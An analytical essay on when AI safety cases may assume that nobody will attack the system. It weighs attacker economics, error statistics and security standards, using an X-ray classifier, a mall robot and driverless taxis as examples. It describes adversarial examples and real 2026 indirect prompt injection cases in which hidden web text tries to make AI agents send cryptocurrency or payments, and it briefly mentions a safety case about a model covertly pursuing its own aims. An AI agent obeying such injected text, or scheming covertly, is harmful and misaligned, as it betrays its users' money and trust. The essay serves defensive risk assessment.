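# Deployment environments where nobody benefits from attacking the system, and how to tell

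## What it means to assume that nobody will attack

Companies, hospitals and regulators often approve an AI system on the assumption that nobody around it will try to make it fail. This is the no-attacker assumption. An attacker here is anyone who tries to make the system fail, obstructs it or damages it, whatever their motive and however crude their method. Both a fraudster who studies the software for months and a teenager who hangs a coat over a camera are attackers.

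The assumption that nobody will attack can be safer for some systems than for others, as three simplified examples show. A chest X-ray classifier takes images from a hospital's own machines and flags those that look diseased for a radiologist. A service robot gives directions and carries parcels in a shopping mall. A driverless taxi carries passengers around a city. Hardly anyone outside the hospital's staff can give the classifier an image, whereas any shopper can block the robot and anyone on the pavement can step in front of the taxi. Yet a stranger has no obvious way to make money from a failure of any of the three.

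### Safety cases and their assumptions

The argument for approving such a system often takes the form of a safety case, usually defined, following UK Defence Standard 00-56, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator, who knows the system best, argues that the system meets it. Critics say there is no good evidence that safety cases improve safety, and the review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006 highlighted how easily they become documents produced only to meet a requirement. Regulators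 still keep adopting them. The first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which a UN forum passed on 24 June 2026, centres on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

What a safety case has to establish is set out most clearly by Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, who divides the task into four claims:

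1. What the requirements ask for is what the customer wants.
2. The world really is as the assumptions have it.
3. A system that follows the specification will meet the requirements, provided the assumptions hold.
4. The finished system does follow the specification, again provided the assumptions hold.

The last two claims are conditional on the assumptions. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification exactly, but if the assumptions are false, the proof doesn't show that the system is safe. Rushby also joins the parts of the argument with a logical "and", so the argument for a claim fails if any of its subclaims is false. The system may still be safe, but the argument no longer gives anyone a reason to believe it is.

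For vehicles, assumptions about the world naturally belong in the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules require a manufacturer to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and moving elements such as other road users. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues for writing all this down because it makes assumptions about an open environment explicit. But the list covers who is on the road and not how they behave. The research group WMG proposed a correction to the UN guidance in April 2026, in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), because an operational design domain includes no definition of traffic behaviour. A manufacturer can list pedestrians at a crossing without considering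 that one might step out on purpose to make a taxi brake.

The description of the environment can be even less detailed for AI software. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not covertly pursue aims of its own. DeepMind had said the argument applied to "internal deployment", but the paper notes that the company did not fully describe which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The paper recommends that reviewers ask developers what environment they had in mind, including any details they never wrote down.

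*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a more explicit worked example, in which a company called RobotCorp lists what its case for an AI coding agent relies on but does not assure. The list includes the internet. RobotCorp is honest to include it, but relying on it is uncomfortable because strangers write much of what a coding agent might read there.

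A safety case should deal with such strangers in its threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what they can do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, point out that two professions use the term differently. Machine-learning researchers declare a threat model as an assumption, while security staff arrive at one by investigating what adversaries can do or have done. The no-attacker assumption is a threat model with nobody in it, and as with any other threat model, it matters whether somebody investigated or merely declared it.

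### Average error and worst-case error

Often nobody even declares it. The assumption comes in through the statistics. Rushby defines the chance of failure as the chance on a *randomly selected* demand, a demand being one occasion on which the system has to act, and splits it into two factors:

P(failure on a demand) = P(failure, if the system is faulty) × P(the system is faulty)

In his account, early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that a protection system had faults. They set the factor on the right, the probability of faults, to 1 and asked for enough random testing to show that the other factor was below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the system had no faults, testing to 1 in 100 would have given the same product for much less money.

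The demand is no longer random if an attacker chooses it. If a fault exists and the attacker knows what triggers it, the chance of failure given a fault rises from 1 in 100 to 1. The product is then 1 in 10, a hundred times the figure that the regulator accepted, even though the system has not changed.

Developers know that a machine-learning model errs on some inputs, and they measure how often. Suppose a model is wrong on 1 ordinary input in 1,000. Over 10,000 ordinary uses, the operator expects about 10 errors, scattered among the users. Someone who keeps trying ordinary inputs in search of a mistake has a 50% chance of finding one within 693 tries and a 95% chance within 2,995. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, that person can then repeat the failing input and get a wrong answer every time.

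Even a few such people can greatly raise the average error rate. If a known failing input makes up 1 use in 1,000, the overall error rate doubles to about 2 in 1,000. At 1 use in 100, it reaches 11 in 1,000.

The average error is the share of ordinary inputs on which the model is wrong, while the worst-case error concerns whether the model is wrong on any input an attacker could produce. Testing on a random sample estimates the average error but gives almost no information about the worst case. Spring and colleagues conclude that when a system has been approved on an accepted rate of false alarms or misses, an attacker who can present inputs that would otherwise be rare violates the terms of that approval.

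An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress that this depends on who supplied the input. The input need not look strange or be a subtle alteration of something else. They call the patient search described above the "test set attack", and they found people carrying it out for fun on "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users fooled the app with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without special knowledge of machine learning.

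An attacker may need very few tries to find an error. Gilmer and colleagues took what was then the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits and drew a line across each image at a random angle. This attack needed no access to the classifier's weights, design or training data, and it took a median of 6 tries to cause a mistake. In earlier work on an artificial dataset, Gilmer and others showed that a powerful attacker could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong on fewer than 1 test input in 100 million. These are small problems from 2018, and today's models are far better, but a low average error rate still does not limit what a determined attacker can find.

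Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on the paper that a model with more errors should be easier to attack, a point that matters for safety cases. He argues that the amount of error is mostly irrelevant to security, which depends on whether an error is easy to find, repeats reliably and carries over from one model to another. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which calculates a small change to every pixel of an image. Random sampling would never find the resulting images, but most undefended models get them wrong with very high probability. Goodfellow seems right, because one error that works every time and can be shared in a social-media post may do more harm than a thousand obscure errors that nobody can reproduce.

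The inputs that make machines fail in public places are often crude. A self-driving taxi's cameras never record exactly the same scene twice, so a subtle change to a road sign may fool the system at noon but not at dusk. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

### Four conditions that sound alike

People who defend the no-attacker assumption tend to slide between four statements:

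- Nobody can reach the system.
- Nobody gains from its failure.
- Nobody wants it to fail.
- Nobody has attacked it so far.

"Nobody benefits" means that nobody gains money, goods, services or competitive advantage from attacking the system. If "benefits" also included amusement or the pleasure of revenge, the phrase would mean that nobody wants the system to fail, which is a much broader claim and much harder to check.

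If nobody can reach the system, or nobody wants it to fail, then nobody will attack it. Knowing that nobody gains from an attack is enough only if people attack solely for gain, and the Not Hotdog users attacked though they gained nothing.

A record without attacks is weaker evidence than it looks that nobody will attack in the future. Rushby describes how, in aircraft certification, some months of failure-free flying with a small fleet justify further months with a larger one. That inference is sound because air will flow over a wing next year as it did this year, but people's behavior can change as they learn and copy one another. Rushby also retells Bertrand Russell's story of a woman who reads the time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, but she has no good reason for it. An operator who infers from a quiet first year that nobody will ever attack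 may likewise hold a true belief without good reason.

The strongest reason to expect no attacks on the X-ray classifier is that few people can tamper with its images. Few is not nobody, since radiographers, the IT department and the supplier all have access to the images, and patients decide what they have on under the gown. If an insurer began to pay according to the classifier's output, someone could immediately gain from an attack, even with no change to the software. Everybody in the mall can reach the robot and practically nobody gains from its failure, so its safety case has to rest on what shoppers feel like doing. The taxi is as exposed as the robot and far more is at stake if it fails, but driverless cars have been on public streets long enough for people to count the attacks.

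Spring and colleagues argue that a vulnerability depends on both a system and its surroundings. Buildings were not vulnerable to aeroplanes before aeroplanes existed, and stickers on stop signs did not matter to machine learning until cars began to drive themselves. They add that trained models differ in how much attacker-controlled input they are exposed to. A network that is defensible in a radiology department can therefore be indefensible on a street corner, so a safety case for one setting does not establish that the same software is safe in another.

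Some designers openly rely on attackers having little to gain. Gilmer and colleagues report that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors knowing that a motivated attacker could fool them, and therefore use them where attackers have little economic reason to try, for instance to catch known malware from unsophisticated criminals.

### What the assumption saves and what it risks

Assuming that nobody will attack saves the most work in testing. If a system handles about 3,000 randomly drawn ordinary inputs without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such inputs. No random sample, however large, supports a comparable claim about the worst input. Testers have to search for that input, and if they find no failure, they may have searched poorly. Gilmer and colleagues recount that by 2018, three papers had together shown 18 published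 defences to be weaker than their inventors had reported.

Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made models less accurate on ordinary inputs, a loss that a developer who leaves attackers out also avoids. For the hospital, this loss affects safety, because a classifier hardened against an attacker who never comes may miss more tumours. The developer also saves money on guards, monitoring and staff to investigate alarms.

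If the assumption is false, the failure rate in the safety case no longer applies. No correction factor can fix it, because the new rate depends on how often attackers turn up and how good they are. Failures also stop being independent. Ordinary errors affect individual taxis at a steady rate that the operator can plan for, but a trick that works on one taxi is likely to work on every taxi running the same model, and on the same afternoon if word spreads.

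Goodfellow thinks that in most cases it is too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. A safety case therefore needs a rule for when to assume an attacker, and there are three competing views about this. The first is that a developer may leave attackers out wherever they would expect to lose more than they gain by attacking. The second, which security standards tend towards, is that a developer should always assume an attacker, because nobody can reliably predict who will attack or what they will want. The third is that people attack for amusement, curiosity, status, anger or protest as well as for material gain, so showing that nobody profits does not show that nobody will try.

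## The view that the attacker's gain should decide

Nobody can defend a system against every possible attack, so a developer has to ignore some. The idea that the attacker's profit should decide which ones comes from researchers studying online crime. They wanted to explain why, although many internet users neglect basic precautions, only a small fraction of them seem to be harmed in any year.

### What an attack has to earn

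Herley sets out the argument in detail in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Most internet users never face a determined attacker. About two billion people used the internet when he wrote, and even if there had been two million criminals, users would have outnumbered them a thousand to one. Herley therefore argues that the model in security textbooks can't be true of the whole internet. In that model, one attacker keeps trying to get at one defender until something works, so the defender has to block every attack, and blocking most of them is no better than blocking none.

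Criminals who want money also have to make a profit. If G is the gain from an attack and C is its cost, they need

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the expected gain, averaged over all attacks, including failed ones. C is everything the attacker spends on finding a victim, breaking in and turning access into money. An attack that brings in $1,000 but works only once in 50 tries earns an average of $20 a try, so it loses money if each try costs $30.

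If the gain were infinite or the cost were zero, the inequality would rule nothing out, and Herley accepts that the textbook picture would then hold. But he argues that no gain is infinite and no attack is free. If attacks were free, criminals would attack every target all the time and spam would drown out all other traffic.

An attacker's largest cost often comes after the break-in. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts a reversible transfer and forwards the money irreversibly. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. According to Herley, the shortage of mules limits this trade far more than the supply of passwords does. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

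Herley also separates attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of victims hardly raises the total cost, so C(2N) is much less than 2C(N). Phishing emails and viruses are scalable. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims, because the attacker has to research each one or be physically near them. Scalable attacks reach everybody, so everybody has to defend against them. Herley therefore looks among the non-scalable attacks for ones that can be ignored.

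Attacks on AI systems can combine both kinds of cost. Finding a trick that fools a whole fleet of driverless taxis is a one-off cost, but somebody still has to perform it in front of each taxi. Hostile text on a web page only has to be written once, and every AI agent that visits the page reads it. Herley's argument is therefore more reassuring about machines in the street than about software that reads the web.

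### Finding a target worth attacking

An attacker who pays for each attempt has to choose targets well. Let d be the share of targets that are worthwhile, meaning that the attack would work and would bring in more than it costs. Let T be the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. Attackers can't see directly which targets are worthwhile, so they go by visible signs, such as an address or an occupation. Herley uses Bayes' theorem to show that, when d is small, the signs must satisfy

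P(signs | worthwhile) ≥ (T/d) × P(signs | not worthwhile)

If 1 target in 10,000 is worthwhile and the attacker needs 1 success in 20, T/d is 500, so the signs must be 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest.

A thief who robs delivery robots on the same terms might face a million parcels, of which 100 are worth stealing. If all 100 carry a telltale label, the thief can break even only if no more than about 1,900 of the other 999,900 carry it too. Few signs are this informative. Herley cites figures showing that mammograms detect about 94% of breast cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. With a sign that informative, the thief would find a valuable parcel about once in 700 robberies.

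A thief who took only parcels with the clearest signs of value would miss most of the valuable ones. In one of Herley's examples, 1 target in 100,000 is worthwhile and an attacker must succeed 1 time in 10 to profit, so the attacker can profitably attack fewer than 1% of the worthwhile targets. Attackers also rely on signs to find worthwhile victims, but they can learn which signs matter only by first finding many such victims.

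The break-even rate T is the cost of one attack divided by the gain from one success. If attacks become ten times cheaper, the required ratio in the example falls from 500 to 50, and once T falls as low as d, the thief can rob robots at random. The argument therefore depends on attacks staying expensive, but in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect language models to make them cheaper.

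*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) uses similar reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm. An attacker who goes after a million people at once has to cover the cost of the whole attack, which can exceed the total takings even when many of the victims would be profitable. The common saying that a user is only as secure as their weakest defence would be right if each user had a personal attacker. The paper's example is guessing passwords from dogs' names. A dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

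Carlini and colleagues use the same accounting to explain why criminals neglect unpopular software. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so the popular program is the better investment. On this reasoning, a shopping mall gets some protection from using an unusual make of robot.

These arguments are about large populations, though, and a safety case is usually about one system. The fact that most users escape harm doesn't show that a system is safe if attackers have good reason to pick it. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that targeting victims individually is worthwhile only where value is both visible and concentrated in a few of them. A large hospital or a taxi company may fit that description much better than an average internet user.

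### When a robust model is worth its cost

Developers can do similar sums for their own side when they consider a robust model, which resists adversarial examples but usually gives up some ordinary accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when the exchange is worthwhile. They use five quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the normal model.
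- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- p is the share of inputs that come from attackers.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
- c_a is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds. In their equation, the robust model is wrong on hostile inputs only as often as on ordinary ones. Both assumptions favour the robust model. The expected cost per input is then

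normal model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

The two models break even when

c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z

The left side of the equation is the harm the robust model prevents on attacks, and the right side is the harm it adds on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to Ap = z. For a model that is 95% accurate and gets 1% of its inputs from attackers, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model is therefore worth having only if it is more than 94.05% accurate.

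Equal costs are unrealistic, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who gets a loan through an ordinary error may pay it back, or a court can make them, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. The equation they print for unequal costs appears to have lost a z, because with equal costs it gives Ap = 1 instead of Ap = z. Solving the break-even condition afresh gives

z = p·c_a·A / (c_n(1 − p) + p·c_a)

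Suppose only 0.01% of inputs are hostile, but each successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Then z is 0.94 points, almost the same as before, although attacks are a hundred times rarer. The table gives further results for a normal model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of hostile inputs | Cost of a successful attack, in ordinary errors | Accuracy worth giving up | Break-even accuracy of the robust model |
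|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points | 94.05% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.0095 points | 94.99% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.94 points | 94.06% |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 0.0095 points | 94.99% |
| 1% | 100 | 47.7 points | 47.3% |

When attacks are rare, the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the cost ratio. A safety case therefore has to show that this product is small, not just that attacks are rare. This is harder to show for a taxi, where a successful attack could kill someone, than for an app that recognises hot dogs.

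Raff and colleagues still advise most companies against robust models, partly because they cost more to build. In 2023 they estimated that robust training could take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing. If every error costs c, the robust model saves c(Ap − z) per input. With a $10 error cost, 1% hostile inputs and a robust model that is 94.5% accurate, the saving is 4.5 cents per input. At that rate, recovering an extra $100,000 in development costs would take about 2.2 million inputs.

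They prefer cheaper measures that reduce p, such as asking users to register with a credit card. They also recommend checking a random sample of the model's outputs to set an upper limit on p. If auditors who can recognise an attack check about 30,000 random inputs and find none, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.01%. But if a successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, even that audit cannot rule out that a robust model would be worth a loss of 0.94 points of accuracy.

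### Whether anyone there is likely to attack

The value of p depends on where people use the model, and that place is also decisive in a philosophical argument by Vandenburgh (2023). In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, he asks when users can know that a model's output is correct. He uses a condition philosophers call safety, which a belief meets if it could not easily have been wrong. This sense of "safety" differs from the one in "safety case".

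His example is a model that reliably tells Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, the model's Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the correct ones are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS.

Vandenburgh treats attackers in the same way. For him, an attacker's ability to fool the model in principle matters only if an attack is likely enough where the model is in use. Visitors to an ordinary zoo know that they are looking at zebras, even though the zoo could fool them by painting mules to look like zebras. A developer can also satisfy the condition by keeping attackers away from the inputs. Vandenburgh makes an exception for places such as social media, where nobody can secure the inputs and the attackers are likely to be sophisticated.

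This supports the gain view only in part, because Vandenburgh makes the likelihood of attack decisive, and the attacker's gain is just one way to estimate it. If teenagers often interfere with a mall's robot, the mall is a hostile environment on his account, whatever they get out of it. His argument also shows that where attacks are common, users lose their grounds for trusting even the model's correct outputs, a harm that Raff and colleagues leave out.

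Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, reaches a similar conclusion about certification. His main example is a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. Under the heading "No adversarial attacks without an adversary", he makes a statistical argument. Developers train a model on the assumption that its inputs are independent samples from one distribution. An adversarial example violates this assumption because somebody constructed it. If real images satisfy the assumption, such inputs will almost never occur by chance, so a developer needs to defend against them only if there is an adversary.

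Valentin also doubts that mathematical guarantees against attack would achieve much. A typical guarantee covers all small changes to one input. Suppose it allows each number in the input to change by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. If the input is a single number, the guarantee covers a fifth of all possible inputs. With ten numbers it covers about one in 10 million, and an image contains thousands of numbers. If there is an adversary, Valentin would rather hide the model's details, restrict access to its training data and keep people away from the sensor.

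His argument works well for precisely calculated changes to pixels, but less well for cruder inputs, some of which turn up by chance. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, note that rotating an image to a particular angle can fool a classifier, and a dermatologist might innocently hold the camera at that angle. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the assumption that inputs in use will look like the training data already includes the assumption that nobody will tamper with them.

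### Attackers take the easiest route

An attacker who weighs effort against gain will also choose the easiest method that works. A vandal, for example, would knock over a stop sign or put a bag over it rather than subtly alter it. Gilmer and colleagues add that designers of self-driving cars have to handle signs that the wind has blown down anyway, as well as pedestrians who wear road signs on their T-shirts. A car that handles missing signs safely already has some protection against the vandal.

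In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could see, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. At a guarded checkpoint, an intruder would rather have a good mask, which also fools the guard, than a pair of glasses that fools only the face-recognition software. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who could break into a hospital's computers and alter a scan unnoticed could more easily alter the patient's record.

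This is a good reason to ignore sophisticated attacks wherever crude ones are available, but not to ignore attacks altogether, because C in Herley's inequality has to be the lowest cost of any attack that works. Stepping in front of a taxi, for example, takes a few seconds. When C is that close to zero, the case for ignoring the attack depends entirely on the expected gain, and even a small gain the developer overlooked can make the attack worthwhile.

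### What has changed since 2023

Spammers and malware authors have been evading filters for decades, but researchers writing between 2018 and 2023 had few other real attacks on machine learning to study. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack in health care. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-known cases in 2023 and argued that many were academic demonstrations or had cheaper remedies than a robust model.

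One of their cases did justify a robust model. Researchers had found that they could get malware past Cylance's antivirus product by adding pieces of text that the product used to recognise harmless files. Any home user could obtain and study the product, and malware authors had an obvious reason to do so.

Since then, companies have released AI agents that read web pages and act on what they find, sometimes with access to their users' money. This has made prompt injection attractive to attackers, who place text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows their instructions instead of its user's. By April 2026, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues could study the prevalence, techniques and objectives of real attacks on the web (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026).

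In several of these attacks, the attacker's material gain is obvious. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the first case it had seen of indirect prompt injection being used to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text that tried to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security) describes another page, which contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for an agent. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

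Herley's model predicts this fairly well. The attack is scalable, the targets can pay, and criminals have begun to use it. But a developer can no longer take the scarcity of attacks in 2023 as evidence that p is close to zero for an agent that reads the open web. The new attacks are much weaker evidence about an X-ray classifier that takes images only from a hospital's own machines.

### Attackers who do not want money

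Herley divides attacks into financial and non-financial ones and models only the financial ones. He leaves it to future research to find out which targets are most at risk from non-financial attacks. Carlini and colleagues also consider only financially motivated attacks, though they note that curiosity and ideology drove many early attacks on the internet.

One of Herley's examples shows why the limit matters. Attackers spent several hours getting into the journalist Matt Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices, but he suffered no direct financial loss. Honan thought he was lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account. Herley argues that Honan was almost certainly wrong, because anyone who tried to make money from such access would probably have been disappointed. This is a fair point about crime as a business, but a safety case is about harm. Honan still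 lost his data, and an unprofitable attack can do as much harm as a profitable one.

Supporters could widen G to include amusement, revenge or publicity. The inequality would then apply to everyone, but a developer could rarely check it. Researchers can find out what a stolen password sells for, but not how much a stranger would value seeing a robot fall over.

The better reply is to limit the claim to professional criminals. A developer can use Herley's inequality to argue that they will leave a system alone, but needs separate evidence about people with non-material motives, such as those who abuse robots for fun. For the mall robot, the inequality rules out only the professional criminals, whom the operator had least reason to fear.

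### Beneficiaries whom designers overlook

Even when money is the only motive, designers can overlook people who could profit from an attack, because they tend to think about what a failure would cost the system's owner. Some formal models encourage this focus. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) calculates an attacker's payoff much as Herley does, but assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. These amounts can be very different. Someone who blocks a taxi, for example, costs the company a fare but earns nothing. The people who profit can also be hard to spot, since someone who gains from a wrong diagnosis may have no ill will toward the hospital and may already have ties to it.

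A wrong reading of a medical image looks at first like a failure from which nobody could benefit. Finlayson and colleagues show otherwise. They altered a photograph of a harmless mole so slightly that no human could see the difference, and a classifier that had been more than 99% confident that the mole was benign became 100% confident that it was malignant. They then describe several people who might want such a result:

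- A doctor who earns a fee for each mole removed would want the classifier to call it malignant, if the insurer pays only on that condition.
- A company testing a drug or device would want the images taken after treatment to look better, if a regulator judges the trial by an algorithm's readings.
- A doctor whose patient badly needs a painkiller might choose words for the medical record that get the prescription past an insurer's risk model. This doctor may gain nothing personally.

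The examples were hypothetical, but the incentives behind them were real. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion a year and describe "upcoding", in which providers bill for a more expensive service than they performed. Other billing practices are much harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors treating obese patients to leave out the billing code for metabolic syndrome and bill for the component diseases instead, because insurers tended to reject the combination of obesity and metabolic syndrome. Many of these incentives come from the American practice of paying for each service, so the same classifier could have more potential attackers in the United States than in a country that pays its doctors a salary.

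The objection that altering a record is easier than altering an image also does not apply to the doctor in the mole example. Raff and colleagues have in mind an intruder who must first break into the hospital's computers, but the doctor takes the photograph and can supply a misleading one without breaking in.

Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) reports Finlayson's view that the threat depends on whether the person who sends in the data has a different goal from the owner of the system that analyses it. A developer can check this for everyone who supplies or handles an input, and should check again whenever someone finds a new use for the output. The X-ray classifier passes this test while it only helps a radiologist decide which images to read first, but an insurer or regulator could start to rely on its output without the developer hearing about it.

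Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that investigators can tell whether anyone altered it later. This would expose invisible changes to the pixels, but not a doctor who tilted the camera or photographed another patient's mole. The researchers expect fraudsters to try photographing another patient's mole first.

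## The view that an attacker should always be assumed

Security engineers tend to distrust arguments about what an attacker stands to gain, because the developer may have overlooked somebody who profits, like the doctor with the mole photographs, or the attacker may not care about profit. They think it is safer to assume that somebody will attack, and then ask how hard the attack would be and how much harm it could do.

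### Why security engineers start from the attacker

*Security in Computing*, a popular textbook by Charles and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger, states a version of this view as the Principle of Easiest Penetration: "An intruder must be expected to use any available ..." (quoted in Herley, 2016, *Unfalsifiability of security claims*).

Read literally, the principle only describes how an intruder behaves once there is one. A hospital that encrypts its network but leaves the X-ray room unlocked has ignored the principle, but that doesn't mean every hospital has an intruder. The Pfleegers add, however, that attackers "can (and will)" use any available means, and Herley observes that people in computer security often treat whatever can happen as if it will. Those people usually justify this by saying that many attacks on computers cost almost nothing.

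There are better reasons to always assume an attacker. A stranger's motives are hidden and can change overnight, for instance when a mall fires a security guard. The capability an attack requires is easier to examine, because testers can try the attack themselves and record how long it takes, what equipment it needs and how much they had to know.

Nor can an operator list everyone who might act. Suppose that on any one visit to the mall, the chance that a visitor attacks the robot is one in a million. With 20,000 visitors a day, the mall has 7.3 million visits a year, and the chance of at least one attack in that year is

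1 − (1 − 0.000001)^7,300,000 ≈ 99.9%

The operator could not identify the seven or so attackers in the mall crowd beforehand, but would be foolish not to plan for them. At the same rate per working day, 200 hospital employees who each work 250 days a year would give the X-ray classifier about a 5% chance of an attack in a given year. Assuming an attacker is therefore nearly accurate for the mall, but overstates the risk in the hospital for the sake of caution.

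In effect, the security engineer splits the risk into factors:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(harm | success)

Someone who argues from what an attacker would gain tries to show that P(attempt) is small. The security engineer sets it to 1 and works on the other two terms, much as the early nuclear regulators in Rushby's account set the probability of a fault to 1.

*Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process* (Šurković, Hanić and colleagues) calls the presence of an adversary the most important difference between arguing that a system is secure and arguing that it is safe. Adversaries behave unpredictably, so the assumptions behind an existing argument can fail without warning. The paper's example is a quarry where driverless electric carriers move the rock. An attacker who floods a carrier's internal network with junk messages could prevent an emergency stop, and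 the danger to people nearby is the same whether the attacker is a rival company or a bored student. Even so, the paper's procedure for analysing attacks includes a step for quantifying the attacker's reward.

### Where motive enters the standards

Not all published standards set P(attempt) to 1. NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, last revised in 2012, gives motive a large role. An analyst rates each adversary's capability, intent and targeting (how far the adversary singles out this organisation), then uses the ratings to estimate how likely the adversary is to start an attack. But even the lowest rating for intent describes somebody who wants to disrupt or deface the organisation's systems.

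IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, mentions motive but ties it to the attacker's skills and resources. Its security level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Levels 2, 3 and 4 protect against deliberate attackers whose motivation rises from low to moderate to high, along with their skills and resources. This makes sense for a power station, where highly motivated attackers may well have government backing. No level describes somebody with a strong motive and simple tools, such as a sacked guard who throws a coat over the robot's camera out of resentment.

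Under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, analysts rate how feasible an attack is and how badly it would affect safety, money, operations and privacy, but they don't rate motive. One method it offers for rating feasibility adds up points for the time an attack takes and for the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity to reach it and equipment. According to Mohamad (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, the standard also requires a structured argument about cybersecurity, similar to the safety cases that car makers already write. Mohamad's example of an assumption that such an argument might state openly is that the analysts have identified all the relevant threats. Analysts who ignore motive still have to make this assumption, and it is about as hard to check as whether anyone intends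 to attack.

A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers harm that a vehicle causes while working as designed, for instance when glare blinds its sensors. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts an assistance system too much and stops watching the road. It excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A person who steps in front of a driverless taxi to make it brake seems to be covered by neither this standard nor ISO/SAE 21434, because the person is acting deliberately and hasn't touched the taxi's electronics, which are the subject of ISO/SAE 21434.

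### Exploitability in place of probability

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance the US regulator reissued on 3 February, states that manufacturers cannot quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. They should therefore assess exploitability instead, which is how easily someone could use a weakness in the device or the system around it. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating that will hold for the device's whole life. The agency expects exploitability to rise over that life, so if a hired tester can break in today, the manufacturer should expect criminals to become better able to do so later.

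The claim about likelihood is reasonable for a new device and a rare, sophisticated attack, because there is no history to learn from. It is too strong for crude, frequent attacks. A mall can count how many times a month shoppers block its robot, and next month's count will probably be similar.

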